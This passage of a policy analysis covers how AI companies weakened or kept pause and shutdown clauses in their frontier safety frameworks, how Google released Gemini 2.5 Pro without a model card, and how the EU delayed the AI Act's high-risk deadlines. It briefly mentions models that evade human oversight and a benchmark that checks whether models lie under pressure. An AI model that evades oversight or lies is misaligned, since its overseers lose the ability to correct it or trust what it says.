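| If running a system makes a catastrophe materially and unjustifiably likelier | xAI "would" temporarily shut it down | xAI "may" temporarily shut it down |

xAI thus improved the framework by extending it to current models and adding two real numbers. Neither number is demanding. MASK checks whether a model contradicts what it otherwise holds to be true when someone puts pressure on it to lie, and a model that did so in 49% of cases would pass. As for the limit on weapons questions, suppose a model answers 5% of restricted questions, just at the limit, and that each answer is independent of the others. Someone who asked 20 such questions would then have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer (1 −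 0.95²⁰). xAI uses further safeguards, including filters that watch conversations for the most sensitive steps in making a weapon, so the real risk depends on more than this rate.

The change from "would" to "may" matters more to the shutdown commitment than the missed deadline does. In February xAI described what it would do in an emergency, but in August it said only that it may take those steps. If xAI had published the August wording in May, it would have met its deadline but still weakened its only shutdown clause.

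xAI became more punctual when the law began to require frameworks. xAI (2025) renamed the document a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework in a version dated 31 December 2025, the day before SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, took effect. In the version of 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) adds a condition on development that the earlier ones lacked. It "will only proceed" with developing, selling or using a model if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. The phrase comes almost word for word from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The shutdown clause still says "may".

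### Google's framework and the Gemini 2.5 Pro report

Google published its Frontier Safety Framework four days before the Seoul summit. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) wrote that the company aimed to have it "fully implemented by early 2025", well before they expected the risks to arise. They did not define full implementation, so outsiders cannot be sure whether Google met this goal.

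On 4 February 2025, six days before the Paris summit, Google replaced the framework with a second version that had a weaker commitment to pausing. In the first version, Google DeepMind (2024) wrote that if a model set off a warning before the safeguards were ready, the company "would put on hold" deployment or development, or take other steps, such as more precise tests, to ensure that no model reached a dangerous capability without adequate security. In the second, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that its response plan "may involve" a hold. It also dropped its target of testing models after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning, and wrote instead that it intended to test them "regularly".

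Google added that its recommended security levels would be effective only if the whole field adopted them, and otherwise "of limited social utility". It made this collective-action argument just as its promise to publish a framework came due. Anthropic used the same argument a year later to justify dropping its pause pledge.

The new version got its first public test within weeks, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. Google said the model beat its rivals by "meaningful margins" but did not publish a model card, the document in which it normally reports safety tests. It told Fortune (2025) that the model had been tested before release. Tulsee Doshi, Google's product head for Gemini, said that the release was "experimental" and that a card would follow when the model went into full production. TIME reports that by then Google had made the model available to all of its hundreds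 of millions of free users.

A short model card came out on 16 April, 22 days after the release. On 28 April Google added 17 pages on specific tests, which showed that the model had improved significantly in areas such as hacking, but not yet to a dangerous level. Google had therefore run the kind of tests its framework calls for, but the public could not read the results until the model had been in wide use for a month.

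In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of a "failure to honour" its Seoul commitments. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, organised the letter. The signatories asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to set a timetable for safety reports, and to name the outside testers (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that its models undergo rigorous checks, including by the British government's AI Security Institute and other third-party testers.

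Google can fairly defend the delay under the letter of the agreement, because the Seoul text calls for risk assessment before deployment and public reporting of what models can do but sets no date for the report. PauseAI itself says in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* that the late model card violated the "spirit" of the first commitment. The defence that the release was experimental is much weaker, because a dangerous model would do as much harm if it were labelled experimental.

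The complaint about outside testing is stronger. Under paragraph VIII, companies are to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders take part in assessing their models. Google's updated card mentioned outside testers but named none, and the company had earlier failed to answer a reporter who asked whether governments had tested the model. After the letter, Google told TIME that it had shared the model with three outside firms and, only after the release, with the AI Security Institute. Its statement that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception" to checks by the institute was true only of checks made after the release.

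Other signatories acted similarly. TIME reports that OpenAI took 22 days to publish a safety report on its Deep Research tool in February. Nolan adds that OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1, which it did not consider a frontier model, and that Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's first one. If several leading signatories can publish late or not at all without clearly breaching the agreement, it lacks a publication deadline.

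Google has since tightened its framework in some respects. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a GovAI researcher's review of the version dated 17 April 2026, welcomes stronger protection against insiders and well-funded thieves, and a new set of lower thresholds that trigger safeguards before the risk becomes severe. But the reviewer finds that the framework does not explain who can block a deployment or when Google will consult outsiders.

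### The governments' shared thresholds

A halt provision that lets each company pick its own limit would work better if governments agreed on the limits, and in Seoul they said they would try to. On 22 May 2024, the day after the company pledges, ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative adopted the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented this as a first step towards common thresholds, with proposals to be ready for discussion before the French summit. The ministers' examples of severe risk included models that help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons and models that evade human oversight.

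This deadline was less demanding than the one the companies had accepted, because the governments aimed only to have proposals to discuss and made no particular party responsible for writing them.

The Paris summit produced no shared thresholds. The hosts had renamed the series from "Safety" to "Action", and the closing declaration dealt mostly with access to AI, sustainability and the public interest. The United States and Britain had backed the Seoul statement but declined to sign the Paris declaration. India hosted the next summit in February 2026, and governments do not appear to have agreed on common thresholds there or since.

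Lawmakers have instead made companies' own thresholds more binding. SB 53, as quoted by METR, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that explains how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk. Signatories of the EU's code must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their model has not reached. Both turn much of the Seoul pledge into a legal or quasi-legal duty but let each company choose its own thresholds. Two developers could therefore train equally dangerous models, and only the one with the stricter framework would have to stop.

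### How many frameworks contain a halt clause

Paragraph IV applied to all twenty signatories, so each should have a process for stopping development. METR compared the twelve published frameworks in December 2025 and found conditions for halting deployment in nine and for halting development in eight. Six frameworks had both, while Cohere's had neither, although it was published on time.

METR counts any passage that bears on halting and quotes each one, so readers can judge how firm it is. The eight clauses on development are as follows.

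| Company | What the clause provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Pause development and deployment until safeguards catch up with a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce | Microsoft judges what is sufficient |
| G42 | Pause development if it cannot reach the necessary level of security | Weak protection against misuse restricts only deployment |
| Magic | Halt development if models pass set benchmark scores before its tests for dangerous abilities are ready | Once the tests are ready, a pause is for "the worst case" |
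| Meta | Stop developing a model at critical risk until it finds adequate safeguards | Applies only if the model would "uniquely enable" the threat |
| OpenAI | Halt at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards | Specifying safeguards is easier than building them |
| Anthropic | Pause training of comparable or stronger models until ASL-3 security is in place | Removed in February 2026 |
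| Google | Treat the risk of further development as acceptable if, for example, safeguards are adequate | Does not say that development otherwise stops |
| Nvidia | Have "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" | Does not say when a pause is necessary |

The first six state that development stops under some condition, but the last two hardly do. Google's is especially loose because security can count as adequate if it matches what other developers apply to similar models. If every developer used that test, they could all pass with poor security.

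Meta's use of the word "uniquely" has a similar effect. If a rival has already released a model that can help with the same attack, Meta's model no longer uniquely enables it, and the duty to stop may never arise. Meta therefore doesn't need a separate escape clause. This makes some sense, since withholding a capability that anyone can get elsewhere protects few people, but it means that a release by the least careful developer can remove Meta's duty to stop.

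Magic, a small company that builds coding models, wrote the clause closest to a deadline-based halt provision. Once a model reaches a specified benchmark score, Magic must finish a set of tests, and development halts by default if they are late. Anyone running the same benchmark could check the score. Anthropic's abandoned promise to define ASL-4 tests in time had the same purpose but did not specify a score. Magic's clause could still fail if the benchmark is a poor guide to dangerous abilities, and the company can rewrite the clause.

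By a strict count, six of the twenty signatories had a clear clause for halting development at the end of 2025, ten months after the deadline. Two changes in 2026 left the count roughly the same. Anthropic removed the most detailed of the six clauses, keeping only promises to delay that depend on its rivals, and xAI added its sentence about acceptable risk. xAI's clause covers every stage of a model's life but, like Microsoft's, lets the company decide what is acceptable.

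## The EU's missed dates for AI standards and guidance

AI companies pledged in Seoul to publish a document by a set date, but under the EU's AI Act they were often waiting for others to act. The first of their duties for high-risk AI systems were to start on 2 August 2026. Before then, two private standards bodies, the European Commission and 27 national governments had to provide technical standards, guidance and supervisors, but nearly everything came late.

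### Why the duties depend on standards

The Act describes the duties for high-risk systems in general terms. A provider, the company that puts a system on the market, must manage the system's risks, train it on suitable data, keep logs, let people oversee it, and make it accurate, robust and secure. The Act does not specify, for example, how accurate a recruitment tool must be or which tests would prove it. Harmonised standards are supposed to provide that detail, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas in which the Commission requested them.

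Following a standard is voluntary, and the duties apply whether or not one exists. But companies that follow a cited standard are presumed to comply, so the authorities have to prove that they have broken the law. For example, a supervisor may suspect that a system for sorting job applications is biased. If the provider followed a cited standard on data quality, the supervisor has to show what is wrong with the data. Without a standard, the provider has to defend methods it chose itself, and it cannot know beforehand what the supervisor would accept. A large company can pay lawyers and auditors to reduce that uncertainty, but a small one may stay out of the market.

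### How a standard is made

The standards bodies are CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national organisations such as Danish Standards. In 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, which drafts the standards. The table lists dates for the committee's first finished standard for the Act, EN 18286 on quality management. The dates for the enquiry and the vote come from two catalogue entries, iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286* and *Artificial intelligence*, and the last two dates come from Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation.

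| Step | Who acts | Date for EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Request | European Commission | May 2023, updated June 2025 |
| Drafting | Experts in JTC 21 | Until October 2025 |
| Public enquiry | Anyone may comment, through the national bodies | From 30 October 2025 |
| Formal vote | The national bodies | Closed 11 June 2026 |
| Adoption | CEN and CENELEC | 12 July 2026 |
| Assessment and citation | European Commission | In effect from 14 October 2026 |

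The Commission controls only the first and last steps, so it can refuse to cite a bad standard but can't finish a late one itself. In reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission said that seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers. They advise on the law and can warn of problems, but they do not draft standards or vote.

### The missed deadlines

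The Commission sent its request on 22 May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. They found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together. CEN and CENELEC then missed the April deadline.

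In June 2025 the Commission updated the request to match the final Act and extended the deadline to August. After the February review, two more months already seemed unlikely to be enough. The European Parliament's research service records that the standards bodies missed the August deadline too.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an "exceptional" package to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes two shortcuts. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a draft that did well in the public enquiry could skip the formal vote, in which case the committee would deal with any comments in the next version of the standard. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that these shortcuts could undermine consensus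 and have serious unintended consequences.

EN 18286 went through a formal vote anyway. When it came out in July 2026, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerated by announcing that "This standard changes everything." EN 18286 covers Article 17 of the Act, which deals with how a provider organises its own work. The standards for Articles 9 to 15, which set the requirements for the AI system itself, were still in development in late October 2026.

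Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) reports that by July the drafts on risk management, cybersecurity and logging were in public enquiry. The drafts on bias and data quality were with the Commission, and their enquiries were due to start in September. EN 18286 took eleven and a half months from the start of its enquiry to citation. At that pace, the Commission would cite the two data standards around the end of August 2027, about three months before the first high-risk duties are now due to apply. Skipping the vote would save some time, but a poor enquiry result would cancel that saving.

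### Why the standards were late

Part of the delay stems from the original timetable. The Commission requested the standards while legislators were still negotiating the Act, and the EU did not publish the final text until July 2024. By then, about 14 of the roughly 23 months CEN and CENELEC first had to write the standards had passed.

JTC 21 also had little existing material it could use. Adopting ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI, would have saved work on quality management. But the Commission decided that it was unsuitable because its definition of "risk" and its overall purpose differed from the Act's, so JTC 21 had to write a new standard.

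In its October announcement, CEN-CENELEC did not directly explain the delay, but it stressed that JTC 21 had the widest participation of any European work on AI standards. Trade unions, consumer groups, small businesses and large technology companies take part, and the committee works by consensus. Seeking agreement among so many groups slows the work but makes the resulting standards more legitimate, which matters because a cited standard becomes part of EU law.

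Outsiders cannot tell which of these causes mattered most, because JTC 21 does not publish its minutes or its members' employers. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman about this secrecy and argued that big technology companies dominated the work. The Commission replied that more than half of the experts in a survey of the committee were independent or came from civil society, public authorities or universities. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November, found no maladministration by the Commission but urged it to press the standards bodies to be more open.

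### The late code, guidelines and authorities

| What was late | Who owed it | Due | What happened | Did companies' duties move? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards for high-risk systems | CEN and CENELEC | April 2025, then August 2025 | One cited in October 2026 | Yes |
| Code of practice for general-purpose models | Outside experts, convened by the Commission | 2 May 2025 | Published 10 July 2025 | No |
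| Naming of national authorities | Member states | 2 August 2025 | Nine of 27 had named both required kinds by 17 June 2026 | Yes, as a contributing reason |
| Guidelines on which systems are high-risk | European Commission | 2 February 2026 | Draft published 19 May 2026 | Yes, as a contributing reason |

The code of practice explains how developers of general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, can meet their duties under the Act. It was ten weeks late, but the duties still began on 2 August 2025, so developers had 23 days to study the final code instead of three months. The consequences were mild, because the Act had always scheduled fines for these developers to start in August 2026.

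These duties have applied for sixteen months without a harmonised standard, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested one. So companies can work under the Act without standards, at least if they have a reasonable substitute. The code is weaker than a standard because it gives no presumption of compliance. It also serves a small number of mostly wealthy developers, whereas the high-risk duties cover companies ranging from hospital suppliers to recruitment start-ups.

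The guidelines matter because a company must first know whether its system is high-risk. Andrews reports in *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems* that the Commission missed its February 2026 deadline and then planned to publish a draft by the end of that month. The Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May. The compliance firm Secure Privacy reports that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of 2026. The Commission was also required to give companies a template for monitoring their systems after sale, but legislators have since replaced it with a voluntary one, due in September 2027.

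Both sides of the argument over the Act used the delay to the guidelines to support their case. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, said that policymakers should give companies "the same breathing room they have afforded themselves". Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act for Parliament, blamed the Commission for concentrating on changing the law instead of carrying it out. She told Andrews that the Act had set the date for the guidelines from the beginning. Her criticism is fair, since the Commission wrote the guidelines itself and did not have to wait for a committee to agree.

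The member states were even slower. Each had to name a market surveillance authority, which checks systems on sale, and a notifying authority, which approves the organisations that certify them. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found most states behind schedule a week before the deadline. Seven months after the deadline, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) counted only eight countries on the European Commission's list of national contact points. By June 2026, the Future of Life Institute knew of 12 states with bills still pending. The Commission had warned that it "may launch" legal proceedings against states that missed the deadline.

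None of these delays automatically postponed companies' duties, because the Act set fixed dates for them that did not depend on standards, guidelines or supervisors being in place. It took a new law in July 2026 to change those dates. In the law's preamble, the European Parliament and Council of the EU cited the late standards, the lack of guidance and the missing national authorities as reasons.

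### Common specifications under Article 41

Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write its own technical rules, called common specifications, when standards are late or inadequate. A company that follows them gets the same presumption of compliance as one that follows a standard. The Commission can use this power only if it has requested a standard and the standards bodies have refused the request, missed the deadline, delivered something that does not meet the request, or dealt inadequately with fundamental rights. It cannot use the power if a standard on the subject has already been cited or is likely to be cited within a reasonable time.

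CEN and CENELEC had clearly missed the deadline, but it was harder to tell whether the standards were likely to be cited soon, because each new target date the bodies announced gave the Commission a reason to keep waiting. Article 41 also applied only from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's annotated copy of the text, *Article 41*. The first high-risk duties were originally due that same day, so the Commission could not have formally adopted common specifications before companies needed them, even if it had wanted to.

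The Commission told the Ombudsman in a February 2026 reply that it was "not planning to develop common specifications" at that stage and might fill the gap with guidance. It would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate. MLex's *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays* reports that officials told EU lawmakers much the same. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have adopted any common specifications for the Act.

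The Commission had some good reasons not to adopt common specifications. A recital in the Act calls them "an exceptional fall back solution", and the National Board of Trade Sweden's *Common Specifications* argues for limiting them to well-defined exceptional cases. Industry experts know more than officials about how to test AI systems, and they might put less effort into a standard if they expected the Commission to overrule them. Still, two missed deadlines and a law about to take effect without any standards look like the exceptional case that Article 41 was written for. The Commission could at least have prepared drafts during 2025 so that they were ready to adopt.

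### Common rules under Article 56(9)

Article 56(9) gives the Commission a similar power for general-purpose models. The Commission could issue common rules if the code of practice was not finished by 2 August 2025 or if its AI Office found the code inadequate. It did not need to, because the code came out three weeks before that date and the Commission endorsed it. If the code had failed, developers' duties would have begun on the day the Commission gained the power to write a replacement, and developers would have gone months without one.

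The Commission used neither fallback. The event that would have triggered Article 56(9) did not happen. One of the two conditions in Article 41 was met, and the Commission chose to wait.

### A fallback that takes effect by itself

Articles 41 and 56(9) both provide that the Commission "may" act. If it doesn't, companies are no better off than if the power did not exist. An automatic fallback changes somebody's position as soon as its condition is met.

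Article 43(3) of the Act contains a small rule of this kind. Some EU product laws let a manufacturer certify its own product, without an outside assessor, if it has followed the harmonised standards for that product. When the product is also a high-risk AI system, the manufacturer may do this only if it has also followed standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for the system. If no such standards or specifications exist, the manufacturer automatically has to pay for an outside assessment, without a decision by any official. Legislators made the rule less clear in July 2026. The new text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), keeps the rule but adds that a manufacturer need not choose outside assessment only because its product has a high-risk AI system as a safety component.

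Article 43(3) protects the public when standards are late, but it puts the burden on manufacturers, who cannot make the committee work faster. A different automatic fallback could have helped them, such as this hypothetical clause: "If the Commission has cited no standard on risk management six months before the duties apply, its published draft becomes the common specification until it cites one." Companies would then have had a text to follow even if the committee and the Commission both missed their dates. However, a poor draft could become binding through inaction, and a company that liked the draft would have a reason to stall the committee.

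The strongest automatic rule in the Act was its start date. Legislators postponed that date but did not amend Article 41. If the data quality standards are still missing in December 2027, the duties will apply anyway, and the Commission will again not have to fill the gap.

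## The Digital Omnibus: the EU moves its high-risk deadlines

In July 2025 the European Commission publicly refused to delay the AI Act. It proposed a delay that November, and the delay was law by July 2026. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, is mainly a stop-the-clock measure, which postpones when duties apply without repealing them. It also narrows some duties and adds new bans.

### From refusal to proposal

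Governments were discussing a delay before industry made its best-known appeal for one. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that Poland's government had drafted proposals that included delaying EU laws already adopted, among them the AI Act's enforcement provisions. The EU had already delayed its rules on corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence. In June 2025 the Commission said it was open to pausing the AI Act if the tools for compliance were not ready in time, according to MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025).

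On 3 July the heads of nearly 50 large European companies asked for a two-year "clock-stop" on duties for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems (Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*). They argued that unclear and overlapping rules could threaten Europe's competitiveness in AI. The signatories included the chip-equipment maker ASML, the aircraft maker Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, which would have to comply with the general-purpose rules a month later (Bloomberg Law's *ASML, Airbus, Mistral Ask EU to Delay Start of AI Act Rules* (2025)).

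The Commission answered the next day. "There is no stop the clock. There is no grace period," its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters, according to the transcript of the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025). He argued that legislators had written the deadlines into law and that the Commission's job was to enforce them. Reuters' *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (2025) notes that companies and several EU countries had been pressing for a pause.

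The Commission could not pause a statute by itself, as Regnier said, but it could propose amendments, and in the same answer he mentioned a simplification package due later that year. A reporter then asked about Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology. According to the reporter, she had told Politico that week that the Commission would decide the following month whether to stop the clock, depending on the standards, and that companies should get a year to comply once the standards were finished. Regnier did not contradict her, so the Commission had ruled out a pause while letting stand a senior member's statement that it would soon decide on one.

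The Commission refused a second time on 22 September, when its official Yvo Volman told a European Parliament committee that "an overall moratorium" on the Act was not being considered (Euronews' *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025)). At the time, the Commission was collecting comments on simplifying its digital laws, and it received 513 by mid-October. On 19 November it proposed a narrower delay, which would postpone the high-risk duties and leave most of the Act's other dates unchanged.

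In its proposal, the Commission attributes the postponement to the late arrival of standards, guidance and national authorities. Some of this was new, since the standards bodies had missed another deadline in August, but a reporter at the July briefing had already pointed out that nobody expected the standards before the summer of 2026. The Commission therefore had most of the relevant information when it refused to postpone the deadlines, so the late standards explain only part of the reversal. Political pressure may explain the rest, or the Commission may have wanted companies to keep preparing until a proposal was ready.

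### How the conditional start date would have worked

The Commission did not simply propose later dates. It wanted the high-risk duties to begin once companies had the help they needed to comply, with a limit on how long that could take:

1. The Commission would adopt a decision confirming that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available. These could include harmonised standards, common specifications and guidelines.
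2. The duties for Annex III systems, such as recruitment tools, would start six months after the decision. Those for Annex I systems, such as the AI in a medical device, would start after 12 months.
3. If the Commission made no decision, or made it so late that these periods ran past the backstop dates, the duties would start on the backstops: 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

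Annex III duties would begin six months after the decision or on 2 December 2027, whichever is earlier.

*EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the law firm MoFo, said the full set of standards might not be available before December 2026. If they had arrived that month and the Commission had confirmed on 1 February 2027 that everything was ready, a company selling software for sorting job applications would have had to comply from 1 August 2027, four months before the backstop. The table shows how a later decision would have changed that date.

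| Commission's decision | Annex III duties start | Annex I duties start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | 1 August 2027 | 1 February 2028 |
| 1 July 2027 | 2 December 2027 (backstop) | 1 July 2028 |
| 1 October 2027 | 2 December 2027 (backstop) | 2 August 2028 (backstop) |
| None | 2 December 2027 (backstop) | 2 August 2028 (backstop) |

A decision on 1 October would have given the company two months' notice that the standards were adequate, instead of six. For Annex III, any decision after 2 June 2027 would not have changed the start date.

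The weak point of this design was the word "adequate", which the proposal did not define. The Commission could have declared itself satisfied with guidelines alone or waited for the last standard. Companies with an interest in the date would have lobbied over that decision, and the Commission would have been judging its own work, since it writes the guidelines. Companies with experts on the standards committee would also have had a reason to work slowly, although the backstop, the design's best feature, capped the delay they could gain at 16 months for Annex III.

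### Why the legislators preferred fixed dates

The European Parliament and the Council dropped the mechanism and kept the backstops as fixed deadlines. On 18 March 2026, two parliamentary committees voted for fixed dates by 101 to 9, with 8 abstentions (European Parliament, *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*). The full Parliament agreed on 26 March, by 569 to 45 with 23 abstentions. It gave "predictability and legal certainty" as its reason in a press release on the vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

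A company that needs a year to redesign and certify a product cannot wait for a Commission decision that gives it six months to comply. It would have to start work before it knew the deadline, or count on the Commission being late. Fixed dates let it plan backwards from a known day and leave no decision for anyone to lobby over.

The legislators gave up two things in return. One was the chance of an earlier start, which now looks like a small loss. The Commission is unlikely to cite the standards on bias and data quality before late August 2027, and six months after that is well past the backstop of 2 December 2027. If the Commission had insisted on a full set of standards, the Annex III duties would probably have started on that date under either system.

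The more serious loss was the link between the duties and the tools for meeting them. The Commission's version would have kept that link in full until the backstop date. The final law has no such link, and neither did the original Act. Under the preamble to the new regulation, the Commission "should ensure" that standards and guidance are in place in due time, but nothing happens if it doesn't.

### Agreement and adoption, April to July 2026

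Before the March vote, the Parliament's research service explained that negotiations with the Council could begin once Parliament had a position (EPRS, 2026). The two sides already agreed on the main point. The Council had settled its own position by 19 March (SCL, *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI*, 2026).

The European Parliament and the Council still failed to reach a deal in April, as SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) records. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* attributes the delay to disagreement over Annex I. The dispute was over how to treat AI inside products that already had their own safety rules.

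This put the postponement at risk, because the original dates would apply without a new law by 2 August, according to Inside Privacy's *MEPs Adopt Joint Position on Proposed Digital Omnibus on AI*. Each side so had a reason to compromise on other matters. They agreed early on 7 May, as Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026) reported. Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, later described the outcome as a limited change for machinery and an outright ban on apps that undress people in photographs.

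On 16 June the European Parliament passed the final compromise text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Parliament's own version had received 146 more votes in favour in March, with only 23 abstentions. It is unclear from the totals which parts of the compromise put members off.

Writers give different dates for the adoption of the law because the procedure had several steps. The institutions' own records settle the matter:

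- Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026.
- The Council adopted the act on 29 June, as the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026) confirms.
- The presidents of the two institutions signed it on 8 July, the date in the regulation's title.
- The EU published it as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 on 24 July.
- It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

For most of those eight months, companies had to prepare for a date that would probably move. On 2 May, EU AI Act Kit, a vendor of compliance templates, was still correctly telling customers that 2 August was binding (*EU AI Act Digital Omnibus (Proposal November 2025)* (2026)). Companies that prepared for that date spent money that those betting on a delay saved.

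### The old and new dates

The table combines the dates in the regulation with those in a summary by the law firm Cooley. A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which companies develop and test AI systems under a regulator's supervision before selling them.

| Rule | Old date | Date now | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties, Annex III (employment, education, credit, policing and other uses) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months later |
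| High-risk duties, Annex I (AI in medical devices, toys, lifts and other products) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months later |
| At least one regulatory sandbox available in each member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 | 12 months later |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 4 months later |
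| The same marking, for newer systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | None |
| Other transparency duties, such as telling people they are talking to a chatbot | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | None |
| Bans on the worst practices | 2 February 2025 | 2 February 2025 | None |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 | None |
| Enforcement of those duties by the Commission's AI Office | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | None |
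| Compliance by older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 | None |
| Bans on sexual images made without consent and on child sexual abuse material | No such ban | 2 December 2026 | New |
| Commission guidelines on combining the Act with product safety laws | No date | 1 August 2027 | New |

Machinery is a partial exception to the table. The legislators removed most of the Act's direct requirements for it and told the Commission to write equivalent ones into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. That is the same deadline as for other products, but the protection now depends on the Commission finishing another set of rules on time. A separate change to the definition of "safety component" takes some systems out of the high-risk category, for example those that only make a product more convenient or efficient. These systems have no later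 deadline because the high-risk duties will never apply to them on that ground.

### The dates that held

The companies that wrote in July 2025 asked for a two-year delay. They got 16 months for Annex III and 12 months for Annex I, but no delay for general-purpose models. Although there was no harmonised standard, the duties for these models, including the most powerful ones, began in August 2025 as planned, and the AI Office's enforcement powers followed on schedule a year later.

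The AI Office also gained powers over AI systems, as distinct from models. It is now the only supervisor of most systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. It may inspect and seal a company's premises, and may charge the company up to 5% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day it delays complying. For a company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion (an invented figure), that would be up to €5 million a day. These powers will make some of the high-risk duties easier to enforce, but they do not bring forward the dates when those duties start.

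The final law gives developers of existing AI systems until 2 December 2026 to start marking AI-generated content, which is later than the original Act required but earlier than the Commission proposed. Under the original Act, developers had to make AI-generated text, images, audio and video recognisable to machines from 2 August 2026. The Commission wanted to give existing systems until 2 February 2027, and Parliament voted for 2 November 2026, according to the European Outdoor Group's *European Parliament adopts its position on AI Omnibus*. The Council's press release describes the final change as a cut in the grace period from six months to three, but the regulation gives four months, from August to December.

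### The new bans

The two bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026, were added after the Commission's November proposal. They followed a scandal involving xAI's model Grok, as reported in Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*.

One ban covers realistic sexual or intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person who has not explicitly consented. The other covers child sexual abuse material. A provider may not put a system on the EU market if its purpose is to make such material, or if it would foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and lacks reasonable safeguards. An organisation or person using a system breaks the bans only by using it to make such material. The legislators wrote that providers may still develop the underlying ability to generate images, so the bans limit what a company may release but do not restrict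 training.

The treatment of these bans is hard to reconcile with the case for delaying the other obligations. The phrase "reasonable and adequate" safeguards is about as vague as many of the high-risk requirements, and providers had less than seven months between the political agreement and the deadline, yet nobody proposed waiting for a harmonised standard. A ban on one kind of output is simpler to follow than a whole system of risk management, and the harm was already happening on a large scale. Even so, legislators evidently treat missing standards as a reason for delay only when they think the duty can wait.

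### Systems already on the market

Article 111 of the Act exempts a high-risk system from the duties if a company placed it on the market before those duties start to apply, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Postponing the start date therefore also exempts more systems, and the exemption has no general end date.

Suppose that in October 2027 a company starts selling a tool that sorts job applications. Under the old timetable, the tool would have had to meet the high-risk requirements from its first day on sale. Under the new one, it is exempt because the requirements take effect two months later. The company can keep selling it to new customers in 2029 or 2032, as long as it doesn't change the design. The legislators specify in the preamble that one lawfully sold unit exempts every later unit of the same type and model.

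A 16-month postponement can therefore remove a system from the rules permanently. How often this happens depends on what counts as a significant change. Developers update most AI software regularly, so many tools will lose the exemption within a few years. Others, such as a scoring system that an employer buys and rarely updates, might keep it for a long time. The clause also gives companies a reason to sell at least one unit before the deadline and then avoid improvements, including those that would make the system fairer or more accurate.

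The exemption is sensible for products already sold, because recertifying them all would be expensive and laws commonly spare existing products. It is harder to justify for units that a company has not yet sold when the law takes effect. The exemption is only temporary for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and users must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the systems have not changed. The bans apply to both old and new systems.

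### The arguments over the delay

The Commission argued that starting on time, without the standards and supervisors in place, would have cost a great deal and achieved little. It estimated that its whole package would save businesses and governments between about €297 million and €433 million, but that figure includes savings from other simplifications as well as the delay. McNamara argued that the law gave companies certainty while "preserving the AI Act's architecture" (European Parliament).

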